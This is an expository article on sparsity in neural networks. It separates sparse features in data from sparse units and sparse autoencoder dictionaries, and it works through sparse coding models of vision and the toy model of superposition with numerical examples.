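# Sparsity of features in the data versus sparsity imposed on a network's code

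## Three places where sparsity can be found: the data, the network's units and the analyst's dictionary

An artificial neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into lists of numbers. Each list belongs to one layer of the network, and each number is the output of one unit, or neuron. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks want to know what these numbers represent, and much of their work relies on the idea of sparsity. A list of numbers is sparse when most of its entries are zero or nearly zero.

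The idea comes from neuroscience. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, describe a sparse code as one that represents each item by strong activity in a relatively small set of neurons, with a different set for each item. Computer models of such codes usually carry a sparsity penalty, a term in the training objective that discourages units from being active. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from sparsity in the data. In this theory, many properties of the world are rare, and a network with no sparsity penalty can pack a large number of them into few units. Unlike the neurons in a sparse code, these units are often active, even though each property they represent is usually absent.

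### Features, units and directions

A feature here is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "this text is in French". Its value is zero when the property is absent. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They used the last definition, while admitting that it is slightly circular. Most of what follows assumes only that there is some list of n features, whose values on a given input make up the vector z.

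The layer under study has m units, and their values on one input form the activation vector h. Each feature is nonzero on a randomly drawn input with probability p, and k is the number of features that are nonzero on a particular input. If all n features share the same p, then k averages np. For example, 10,000 features with p = 0.001 give an average of ten active features per input. Elhage and colleagues define sparsity as S = 1 − p, so p = 0.001 corresponds to a sparsity of 0.999.

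The feature values z are usually assumed to be related to the activation h by a *linear representation*, in which each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the m-dimensional space of activations, and h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value. In symbols, h = z₁w₁ + … + zₙwₙ, or h = Wz, where the columns of W are the directions. The assumption concerns only how the layer stores a feature, such as whether a text is in French; working out the answer may still take a lot of nonlinear computation. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested the assumption on an image network with pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of both together. The activations for the elephant and the ball added up to roughly the activation for the combined picture. Over ten examples of this kind, the effect was statistically clear in the activations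 but did not show up in the raw pixels. The assumption may not hold for every feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, though they add that several correlated one-dimensional features could produce the same circle.

*Superposition* is a linear representation of n features in a layer with m dimensions, where n is greater than m. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, and reading one feature off the activation also picks up a little of the others. This error is called interference. Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder be able to recover the features to a stated accuracy.

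Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). In their example, two units represent three features, the amounts of red, green and blue, along directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A dark red (red at 1/3 only) gives the activation (0.33, 0). A salmon with red at 1 and both green and blue at 2/3 gives the same activation, because the green and blue cancel most of the red. The activation alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two colours. But if no colour ever contains more than two of the three primaries, salmon never occurs and each activation corresponds to exactly one colour, so two numbers are enough to recover all three amounts. In general, Ivanitskiy and colleagues expect superposition where active features are far fewer than units and units are far fewer than features (k ≪ m ≪ n).

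### L0 and L1

Two measures of sparsity, L0 and L1, recur throughout this literature. The L0 of a vector is the number of its nonzero entries, so k is the L0 of z. The L1 is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

L0 and L1 can rank vectors differently. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 1, while (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an L0 of 4 and an L1 of only 0.4, because L1 depends on the size of the entries as well as how many are nonzero. Researchers still train with L1 because it changes gradually as the values change. L0 jumps when an entry reaches zero and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient for training. Among vectors of equal Euclidean length, L1 is also lower for those whose magnitude is concentrated in a few entries. For example, (1, 0) has an L1 of 1, while (0.707, 0.707) has an L1 of about 1.41.

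The terminology is confusing. Mathematicians call L0 itself the "sparsity" of a vector, so, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues note, a vector is more sparse when its sparsity is smaller. With S, by contrast, a larger value means more sparsity. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, point to another confusion, between "sparse" as a comparison of two networks and "sparse" as an absolute description, for which there is no agreed boundary.

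### Sparse features, sparse units, sparse dictionaries

Sparsity in the data means that each feature is present in few inputs, so p is small. Elhage and colleagues think this holds for many features of the natural world. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. This claim is about z and could be true even if no network existed.

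In the network's units, sparsity means that few of the m entries of h are nonzero on a given input. An experimenter can measure this directly, without knowing what any of the features are.

The analyst's dictionary is a set of directions whose weighted sums reconstruct the activations. It is overcomplete if it has more directions than the activations have dimensions. *Dictionary learning* estimates the directions and their weights together from unlabeled activations, so that each activation can be rebuilt from few directions. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide one-layer network that reconstructs another network's activations under a sparsity penalty, or a hard limit, on its own hidden units, called latents. In Anthropic's report *Towards monosemanticity*, dictionary learning split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The analyst's list of weights is the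 sparse code, and the neurons' activations are what it encodes. As Elhage and colleagues observe, this reverses the usual picture in neuroscience, where the neurons are the sparse code for a stimulus.

Sparse features do not guarantee sparse units. Suppose a network represents two features with two units, and each feature is present in 5% of inputs. If the features' directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), an input that contains only the first feature, at full strength, gives the activation (1, 0), and one unit fires. If both directions are rotated by 45°, the same input gives about (0.71, 0.71), and both units fire. Each feature is still present in 5% of inputs, the directions are still perpendicular, and anyone who knows the rotation can undo it without loss.

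The effect is much larger with more features. Suppose a layer has 100 units and represents 100 features, and each feature is present independently in 5% of inputs, at varying strengths. If every feature has its own unit, an input activates five units on average. After a rotation that gives every feature some weight on every unit, a unit is certain to be inactive only when all 100 features are absent, which happens on about 0.6% of inputs (0.95¹⁰⁰). On the other 99.4%, practically every unit is active.

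This layer has as many dimensions as features, so there is no superposition. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about distributed codes in the brain, where every neuron can help represent every input even when the code has no more features than dimensions. Dense units are therefore equally poor evidence of superposition and of dense features.

Foldiak and Endres note that an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation, preserves whatever a linear readout could extract from a code. They raise the possibility of defining a code's sparseness as the highest that any such transformation can achieve. This definition makes the rotated layer as sparse as the original, but it does not solve the problem of superposition. In the colour example, no invertible transformation of the plane can place three different directions on two axes, so at least one pure colour will always need both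 units. Giving each colour its own number takes three numbers, and therefore an overcomplete dictionary.

Sparse units do not guarantee a sparse description in the analyst's dictionary either. A layer that only produces (1, 0) and (0, 1) has one active unit per input, but an analyst whose dictionary consists of (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) needs both elements to describe each output. A dictionary of the unit axes would need only one, but the analyst's method may or may not find it.

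For interpreting networks, the most important distinction is between sparsity in the analyst's dictionary and sparsity in the features. An analyst can always get a sparse code by making the dictionary large enough. Suppose every feature is present on every input, and the analyst has stored 10,000 activations. A dictionary with one direction per stored activation can reconstruct each of them perfectly from a single element, giving an L0 of 1, even though nothing in the data is sparse. Analysts normally avoid this extreme because their dictionaries are much smaller than their data sets. But the sparsity penalty still pushes an SAE to use few elements whether or not the features are sparse, so a low L0 is at least partly a result of the analyst's choices.

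### Few inputs per unit, or few units per input

Even for a network's own units, "rarely active" can mean that a unit responds to few inputs (*lifetime sparseness*) or that an input activates few units (*population sparseness*). The table gives three codes in which four on/off units respond to four inputs. Each string lists units 1 to 4 in order, with 1 for active and 0 for silent.

| Code | Input A | Input B | Input C | Input D | Share of inputs that activate a unit | Share of units that an input activates |
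|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per input | 1000 | 0100 | 0010 | 0001 | 25% for every unit | 25% for every input |
| All units together | 1111 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 25% for every unit | 100% for A, 0% for the others |
| One unit always on | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 100% for unit 1, 0% for the others | 25% for every input |

Each code has 4 active entries out of 16, so the average is 25% over either units or inputs. Foldiak and Endres point out that these two averages always agree for on/off units, because both divide the same total by the same number. The two measures can differ only for individual units and inputs. If all the units fire only for input A, each unit is selective, but input A activates the whole layer. If one unit is always on and the rest are always off, each input activates only one unit, but that unit's activity can't be used to distinguish the inputs.

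For graded responses the averages can differ too. *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, by Berkes, White and Fiser, uses a standard measure of sparseness. For N responses r, it equals [1 − (mean of |r|)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/N), which is 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when a single response carries all the activity. The measure gives lifetime sparseness when applied to one unit's responses across inputs, and population sparseness when applied to all units' responses to one input. In the code where all units fire together, each unit's lifetime sparseness is 1 and the population sparseness of input A is 0, the largest difference the measure allows. Berkes and colleagues note that the averages coincide when units are statistically independent, but these units are perfectly correlated. Foldiak and Endres use perfectly correlated units to show that a penalty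 on each unit's activity alone does not guarantee a sparse code. The code must also permit an accurate reconstruction of the input.

The same distinction applies to features: p is the lifetime quantity and k is the population one. If 1,000 features are independent and each has p = 0.01, then k is around 10 and rarely above 20. If the same features always occur together, p is still 0.01, but one input in a hundred contains all 1,000. Features interfere when they are active at the same time, so a small p limits interference in a superposed code only if the features don't tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues treat the chance that features co-occur as a central quantity, and say that this sets their work apart from the neuroscience they had read.

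### The puzzle

Language models are usually trained to predict text, with no penalty for active units. Dictionary learning nevertheless assumes that each activation is a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary, and it often yields latents that a person can interpret.

Foldiak and Endres suggest why a search for sparse components might work on a stimulus. An image with millions of pixels has relatively few causes, such as the objects in the scene and their positions. Klindt and colleagues extend this idea to networks, proposing that sparse causes produce the data, that the network represents those causes linearly in fewer dimensions, and that sparse coding recovers them from the activations. Each of these steps could fail. A network might discard the causes or blend them beyond recovery, and the dictionary of 10,000 stored activations shows that a sparse code can exist where no sparse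 causes do. In a later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their series of interpretability reports, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that these were the "true features", and left open whether features are only a useful abstraction. These networks were not trained to be sparse, so it is still unclear why a method that assumes sparsity should find anything true in them.

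## Sparse coding: charging a code for being dense

Dictionary learning took the assumption of sparsity from vision research. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a model that learns to describe small patches of photographs with a set of patterns, called a dictionary. For each patch, the model computes a code, which is a list of numbers giving the amount of each pattern in the patch. Olshausen and Field also treat each number as the activity of a simulated neuron, so the sparse code here consists of the activities of the network's own units.

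### The model and its two loops

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, write an image as a weighted sum of *basis functions*, their name for the patterns:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of one pixel, φᵢ is the i-th basis function, and its coefficient aᵢ is the amount of it in the image. Basis functions may overlap, so they need not be perpendicular to each other. Training minimises this cost:

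E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σᵢ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over pixels, and the second is the sparsity penalty. The function S rises as a coefficient moves away from zero, σᵢ is the root-mean-square size of coefficient i over many images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S(x) (|x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²)) and got similar results with all of them.

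The algorithm has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop holds the basis functions fixed, takes one image, and adjusts the coefficients until the cost stops falling. If every σᵢ is 1, each coefficient changes at a rate proportional to

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/2) S′(aᵢ)

where bᵢ measures how well basis function i matches the image, Cᵢⱼ measures how much basis functions i and j overlap, and S′ is the slope of the penalty. A good match pushes the coefficient up. Overlapping basis functions that are already active push it down, because they have already accounted for part of the image. The penalty pulls it towards zero.

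The outer loop changes the basis functions. Once the coefficients have settled for a batch of images, the algorithm subtracts each reconstruction from its image, multiplies the remainder by aᵢ, averages over the batch, and adds a small multiple of the result to φᵢ. If a basis function tends to be active when the reconstruction is too dark in one corner, it becomes slightly brighter in that corner. An SAE learns its dictionary in a similar way but computes its latents in a single pass instead of using an inner loop.

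Doubling every basis function and halving every coefficient halves an L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki explain in *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture* that the basis functions would grow without bound if unconstrained. The algorithm therefore rescales them during training to hold the variance of each coefficient at a set level.

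### What the penalty does to one coefficient

Suppose the dictionary has a single element of length 1, the input is x times that element, and the penalty on the element's coefficient a is λ|a|. The loss is (x − a)² + λ|a|. For positive a, its slope is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, an input of x = 1 gets a coefficient of 0.8. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, for a total loss of 0.36, compared with 0.40 for a perfect reconstruction.

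For an input of 0.1, the formula gives −0.1, but it holds only for positive a. A negative coefficient would increase both the error and the penalty, and a positive one would add more to the penalty than it removed from the error, so the best coefficient is exactly 0. In general, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 sets the coefficient to zero for every input between −0.2 and 0.2, and moves it 0.2 closer to zero for inputs outside that range.

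Other penalties behave differently. The table gives the best coefficient for three inputs, again with λ = 0.4. It includes a squared penalty for comparison, although Olshausen and Field did not use one.

| Penalty on a | Input 0.1 | Input 1 | Input 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| λ times a² | 0.07 | 0.71 | 7.14 |
| λ times the absolute value of a (L1) | 0 | 0.80 | 9.80 |
| λ times log(1 + a²) | 0.07 | 0.80 | 9.96 |
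| λ times −e^(−a²) | 0.07 | 0.83 | 10.00 |

The squared penalty shrinks every input by the same proportion, so it doesn't concentrate activity in a few coefficients. The two curved penalties that Olshausen and Field tried shrink small inputs by nearly 30% and leave large ones almost intact. Only L1 produces exact zeros. Olshausen and Field therefore define a sparse code by the shape of each coefficient's distribution, which should have a high peak around zero and heavy tails, so a coefficient can be sparse without ever being exactly zero.

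### Choosing between overlapping elements

When the dictionary has more than one element, the penalty also affects which elements the code uses. Suppose the dictionary consists of (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, all of length 1. The first two elements reconstruct the input (1, 1) exactly with coefficients of 1 and 1, for an L1 norm of 2. The diagonal reconstructs it alone with a coefficient of √2, for an L1 norm of about 1.41, so the penalty favours the diagonal.

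The calculation gives the same code however the input arose. The two coordinates might be neighbouring pixels that one large bright object covers, in which case the diagonal corresponds to a real cause. Or they might be pixels that two small objects happen to brighten at the same moment.

Using the diagonal can lower L1 even when it doesn't reduce the number of active elements. For the input (1, 0.2), the first two elements give an L1 of 1.2, while the diagonal at 0.28 and the first element at 0.8 give about 1.08. Both descriptions have two active elements, so their L0 is the same. Using the diagonal as a shared component lowers L1 for any input whose coordinates are both positive.

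The inner loop reaches such solutions through competition. For the input (1, 1), each axis element has a match of 1 and the diagonal has a match of 1.41. With λ = 0.4, the diagonal settles at 1.21. Because it overlaps each axis element by 0.71, it reduces each one's match by 0.86 to 0.14, which is below the threshold of 0.2. Both axis elements end up inactive, although each matches the input quite well.

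In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) modeled an image as a linear sum of basis functions. The coefficients, however, are not a linear function of the image, because the code uses only the basis functions needed to represent a given image. They suggested that this could explain some weak nonlinearities in the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

### Edges from photographs

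The model was meant to explain *simple cells* in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. These cells have three well-documented properties. Each responds to a small region of the visual field (it is *localised*), to lines or edges at a particular angle (*oriented*), and to detail within a limited range of sizes (*bandpass*).

Olshausen and Field trained 144 basis functions on patches of 12 × 12 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. Nearly all the functions became localised, oriented and bandpass, though those for the coarsest detail spread over more of the patch. The training objective has no term for edges, angles or cells. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* describes a larger run with 192 functions and patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. On average, these functions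 covered a range of 1.1 octaves in spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling) and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. The corresponding figures for simple cells are about 1.5 octaves and 2, so the match was good but not exact.

Earlier researchers had tried to explain simple cells with *principal components analysis* (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variance in the data as possible. On natural images, it produces patterns that extend across the whole patch, and most of them don't resemble any known cell. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which in photographs mainly reflect the similarity of nearby pixels. These correlations determine how much of each spatial frequency the images contain, but not phase, which is where the waves of different frequencies line up. Edges occur where these waves line up, so PCA cannot detect them.

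Olshausen and Field illustrate this by randomizing the phases of natural images. The edges and objects disappear, leaving only cloudy noise, yet PCA produces components that look identical to those from the original photographs.

*What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) had already contrasted compact codes with sparse distributed codes. PCA produces a compact code, which describes images with fewer units. A sparse distributed code does not reduce the number of units. All its units are equally likely to respond across the whole range of images, but each has a low probability of responding to any one image.

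### The penalty as a claim about the data

Olshausen and Field credit George Harpur, another researcher on sparse codes, with pointing out that the cost function has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that each image is a sum of basis functions, weighted by coefficients drawn from a probability distribution (the *prior*), plus Gaussian noise. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a set of coefficients given an image is proportional to the probability of the image given those coefficients, multiplied by their prior probability. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which the first term becomes the squared error and the second becomes the penalty. Minimising the cost function is therefore the same as finding the most probable coefficients for the image.

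Each penalty therefore corresponds to a prior. *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999) derives the L1 penalty from a Laplacian distribution, whose density falls by a constant factor with each equal step away from zero. The penalty log(1 + x²) corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails, and −e^(−x²) to a sparse distribution with no standard name. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) also interprets learning the basis functions statistically, as a search for those that make the observed images most likely.

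On this reading, λ should be estimated rather than chosen freely. If the noise has variance v and the coefficients have mean absolute value β, the matching L1 penalty has λ = 2v/β. The value of 0.4 in the examples above would be right for a noise variance of 0.1 and a mean absolute value of 0.5. If the true coefficients were twice as large on average, λ should be 0.2, and 0.4 would shrink them too much.

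In the example with three elements, a Laplacian prior with β = 0.5 gives the code that uses only the diagonal about 3.2 times the prior density of the code that uses both axis elements (e raised to the power 0.59/0.5). This preference is sensible if the world has a diagonal cause about as common and strong as the other two. If there is no diagonal cause, the preference is a mistake, because the correct prior would fix the diagonal's coefficient at zero.

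A Gaussian prior gives the squared penalty from the table. Lewicki and Olshausen show that in the noise-free case this prior makes the code a linear function of the image. It also makes the whole model of images Gaussian, so the model, like PCA, can represent only pairwise correlations. Images are known not to follow a Gaussian distribution, and Lewicki and Olshausen conclude from this that a good model of images needs a non-Gaussian prior, and therefore a different penalty.

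The prior might still describe the data badly, because a Laplacian is only mildly sparse. With β = 0.5, it puts just 33% of coefficients within 0.2 of zero, and it almost never generates an exact zero. In contrast, a feature present in one input in a thousand is exactly zero 99.9% of the time. The exact zeros in an L1 code come from choosing the single most probable set of coefficients.

Olshausen and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of Gaussians would better capture the sharp peak at zero, but they found it much harder to optimise. *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior* (Olshausen and Millman, 2000) gives each coefficient a discrete variable that determines which of two or three Gaussians it comes from. With two Gaussians, this variable works as an on/off switch, which is closer to a feature being either present or absent.

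All these priors also treat the coefficients as independent. This is at best an approximation for photographs, because a long contour, for example, activates several edge detectors in a row. In a later hierarchical model of images, Lewicki replaced this assumption with a distribution fitted to how the coefficients' variances are related.

### Sparse structure in natural images

Olshausen and Field chose sparsity because they conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", not just because it made the simulated neurons look right. Sparse structure means that any given image can be described with a small number of descriptors from a large set. The classic theory therefore contains both kinds of sparsity. The conjecture is about the data, and the penalty on the units is a way to find a code that takes advantage of that structure.

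This view goes back at least to Field (1987), who compared codes using localised, oriented filters on six natural images. Field noted that such codes would be inefficient for many classes of image but argued that they suit natural ones. Field (1994) measured how sparsely such filters responded to 55 natural scenes, using kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Kurtosis was highest when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the visual cortex.

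Fixed linear filters give better evidence about the data than a trained sparse code does, because no penalty acts on the filters' responses. *Natural Images* (Graham and Field, 2009) compares a photograph with noise that has nearly the same pairwise correlations. Every linear filter gives a Gaussian distribution of responses to the noise, but some filters give non-Gaussian distributions for the photograph. The filters are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the images.

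By contrast, the sparseness of Olshausen and Field's trained code has two sources. Before training, with random basis functions, the inner loop already gave coefficients with a kurtosis of 7 (a Gaussian distribution has 0), which Olshausen and Field attribute to the penalty. Training on photographs raised the kurtosis to 20, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. Only this increase reflects a fit between the basis functions and the images.

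They also tested whether the algorithm could recover known causes. They made artificial images from sparse combinations of single pixels, gratings, or overlapping localised waves, and in each case the algorithm found the components they had used. All of these images were built from sparse causes, so the tests can't show what the algorithm produces when the data has none.

Graham and Field write that the outputs of these networks are sparse because the data has a sparse structure. They add that a network could easily force its outputs to be sparse whatever the input, but this would not code the input efficiently.

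### Energy and readout

Other arguments for sparse codes have less to do with the statistics of images. *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004) lists four possible advantages: associative memories can store more, the structure in natural signals becomes explicit, later stages of processing can read the code more easily, and the brain saves energy. The second depends most directly on the data, since the structure must exist before a code can reveal it.

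The energy argument would apply to almost any input. Graham and Field cite estimates by Attwell and Laughlin (2001) and Lennie (2003) of the energy that nerve impulses consume. Both imply that cortical neurons must fire less than once a second on average, and probably less than once every five seconds. Lennie estimated that only about one cortical neuron in 50 can be highly active at any moment. If an animal lived among images of pure noise, its neurons would face the same limits, even though no sparse code of those images would reveal any causes.

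The argument from readout is that a sparse code makes learning easier for whatever uses it. Graham and Field give the example of learning that two objects often occur together. If a single neuron represents each object, the learning rule only has to strengthen the connection between two neurons that fire at the same time. If a pattern of activity over 100 neurons represents each object, the rule has to be far more complicated. This advantage depends on how the code assigns neurons to objects, so silencing neurons would not be enough to provide it.

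These arguments can support the same penalty but imply different things about what using it will reveal. A brain might have sparse activity only to save energy, and Berkes and colleagues question whether the visual cortex is optimised for sparse activity at all. Using sparse coding to discover causes in data depends on the conjecture about sparse structure, which can fail for some kinds of data.

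### Hands and faces

Chakra Chennubhotla and Allan Jepson, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, applied sparse coding to sets of images that each showed a single kind of object, either faces or gesturing hands. They had hoped for basis functions that corresponded to the whole object and to its parts, such as fingers or a mouth, but in *Sparse coding in practice* they describe their experience as negative.

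Some of the difficulties they describe concern the algorithm. One of their artificial examples has the same geometry as the dictionary with three elements, but with a real diagonal cause. A window two pixels wide lands at random on an image. If both pixels fall on the same object, their brightness varies together, along the diagonal. If an edge separates them, they vary independently, and the two-pixel images lie along the two axes. Together, these images form three arms when plotted in the plane. Sparse coding found all three arms when it had three basis functions, but with only two it settled on a perpendicular pair that mixed the arms and looked like edge detectors.

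The edges that Olshausen and Field found might therefore be a compromise forced by too small a dictionary. They used 144 basis functions, as many as there were pixels in a patch, whereas Chennubhotla and Jepson needed nine for artificial images of five pixels with at most one edge. Lewicki and Olshausen provide some evidence against this explanation. Their dictionary, trained on natural images, had twice as many basis functions as pixels, and nearly all the functions were still localised and oriented. A much larger dictionary might have given a different result.

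The hand images showed about six distinct gestures. Chennubhotla and Jepson first used PCA to reduce them to ten dimensions, then looked for 11 and for 16 components. The resulting basis functions spread over the whole image in alternating light and dark regions and did not correspond to fingers. To check whether the data suited a sparse prior, they plotted the first principal component's coefficients against three of the others. Sparse causes should produce arms in such plots, because most images would contain only one strong cause. The arms were clearly visible in their artificial data but absent in the hand images. Chennubhotla and Jepson concluded that it was unclear whether a sparse prior was appropriate.

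The plots are suggestive but not decisive. They show only a few of the ten dimensions, and if several sparse causes are active in most images, their combinations fill the space between the arms. The evidence on faces is weaker. Chennubhotla and Jepson report no sparse coding results of their own for their 400 face images. They cite a thesis by Marian Bartlett, who used a related method, independent component analysis, and they describe the basis functions she obtained as "holistic".

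A simple explanation may be that the parts they were looking for are not rare in these images. Almost every picture of a face contains a nose and a mouth, and a picture of a hand usually shows several fingers. A code with one element per part would therefore have many active elements for every image and would be penalized for it. With only six gestures, a code that used a few patterns covering the whole hand might well be penalized less. In landscape photographs, by contrast, an edge at a particular place and angle is usually absent. Whether a part is a sparse feature depends on the collection of images as well as on the object.

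Chennubhotla and Jepson moved the penalty from the coefficients to the basis functions, penalising dense basis functions and leaving the coefficients free to be dense and correlated. Their method, presented in full in *Sparse PCA* (2001), starts from the principal components and rotates them so that each involves fewer pixels. On the hands and faces it produced the localised parts they wanted. But a penalty on the number of pixels favours localised patterns whatever the images contain. Chennubhotla and Jepson note that when the pixels are all independent, so that there is no structure to find, the method gives the sparsest basis possible, with one pixel in each basis function.

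## Superposition: rare features lead to a dense code

Like Olshausen and Field, Elhage and colleagues assume that most features of the world are rare, and they refer readers to Olshausen's work for the reasons. But they build this assumption only into the data, not into the network's training objective.

### The toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues generated artificial ones. Each of n features is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic version, the features are independent and share the same probability p = 1 − S of being active. Elhage and colleagues think of the feature vector z as the activations of an imagined larger network with a neuron for every feature.

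The toy network first compresses z into m units, where m is smaller than n, by computing h = Wz. It then tries to rebuild the features from h:

ẑ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. To estimate feature i, the network measures how far h extends along that feature's own direction wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias), and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average over inputs of

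L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much errors on feature i count. Real tasks also need some features more than others. A network that has to tell dog breeds apart, for example, benefits a great deal from detecting floppy ears.

This loss does not depend on how many units are active. The reconstruction depends on W only through the products wᵢ·wⱼ, and rotating all the directions together leaves these products unchanged. A rotation can therefore turn sparse units into dense ones, as in the earlier example with 100 units, without changing the loss, unless the loss includes a further term such as an L1 penalty on h.

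### Twenty features in five units

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five units, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. For comparison, they also trained a linear model, identical except that it has no ReLU.

The linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the other 15, however rare the features were. It gave each of the five a direction perpendicular to the others, and for each dropped feature it always output that feature's average value. The top five features carry about 83% of the total importance, so the model failed to reconstruct about 17% of the importance-weighted variance.

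The ReLU model behaved the same way when every feature was active on every input. As the features became rarer, it represented more than five. The less important features began to share dimensions first, while the most important kept their own. They shared in *antipodal pairs*, in which two features have exactly opposite directions. When the features were very rare, all of them shared dimensions in more complicated arrangements, and the biases became negative. Networks with 80 features and 20 units behaved similarly, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results.

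### Benefit and interference

For the linear model with the best biases, the loss is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues adapted this expression from work on linear networks by Saxe and colleagues. They call the first sum *feature benefit*. It falls to zero as each direction approaches length 1, so it rewards the network for representing features. The second sum is interference, which grows when directions overlap.

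Rarity affects this loss only through the variance of a feature, p/3 − p²/4, which multiplies both sums. As features become rarer, the gain from representing one more of them and the error from the extra overlap change by the same factor. The best W is therefore the same at every p, and it never represents more than m features.

To see what the ReLU changes, Elhage and colleagues sort inputs by the number of active features:

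L = Sⁿ L₀ + p Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p² Sⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ

Each Lₖ adds up the losses for all the ways in which exactly k features can be active. L₀, the loss on an empty input, only penalises positive biases. If the active feature has the value 1, L₁ is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

This resembles the linear loss, but the ReLU now acts on the interference. If wⱼ·wᵢ is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, which is the correct output for an absent feature. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps, but it also lowers the output when feature j is present. Some overlap is therefore harmless as long as only one feature is active. When several are active, their interference can add up and can also distort the active features' own outputs.

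The harm from overlap thus depends heavily on how often features are active at the same time. The table gives the share of inputs with no, one, or several active features when n = 20.

| p | No active feature | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 99.998% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 27% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 2% | 0.02% |

Among inputs that contain at least one feature, about one in eleven contains two or more when p = 0.01, and about one in a hundred does when p = 0.001.

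### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be worked out by hand. Two equally important, independent features must share a single unit. Each is active with probability p and, when active, has a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Suppose the two features have directions +1 and −1, with no bias. Then h = z₁ − z₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If z₁ = 0.8 and z₂ = 0, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If z₂ = 0.3 instead, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, each too low by 0.3. Whenever both features are active, both outputs are too low by the smaller of the two feature values. The square of this smaller value averages 1/6, so the squared error summed over both outputs averages 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected squared error is p²/3.

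The alternative is to give the unit to one feature and always output the other's mean, p/2. The expected squared error is the variance of the dropped feature, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing gives a lower error when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which means p is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

| p | Cost of opposite directions | Cost of keeping one feature | Inputs on which the shared unit is active |
|---|---|---|---|
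| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.000033 | 0.0033 | 2% |

At p = 0.1, dropping a feature causes about nine times as much loss as sharing, and at p = 0.01 about a hundred times as much. Without the ReLU, each output would contain all of the other feature as error. Sharing would then cause exactly twice as much loss as dropping a feature at every p, even with the best biases.

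The threshold is lower when one feature matters less than the other. If errors on the minor feature count I times as much as errors on the major one, where I is less than 1, sharing is better when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). For I = 0.1 the threshold is 0.16, so a minor feature has to be quite rare before storing it justifies the added error on the major one.

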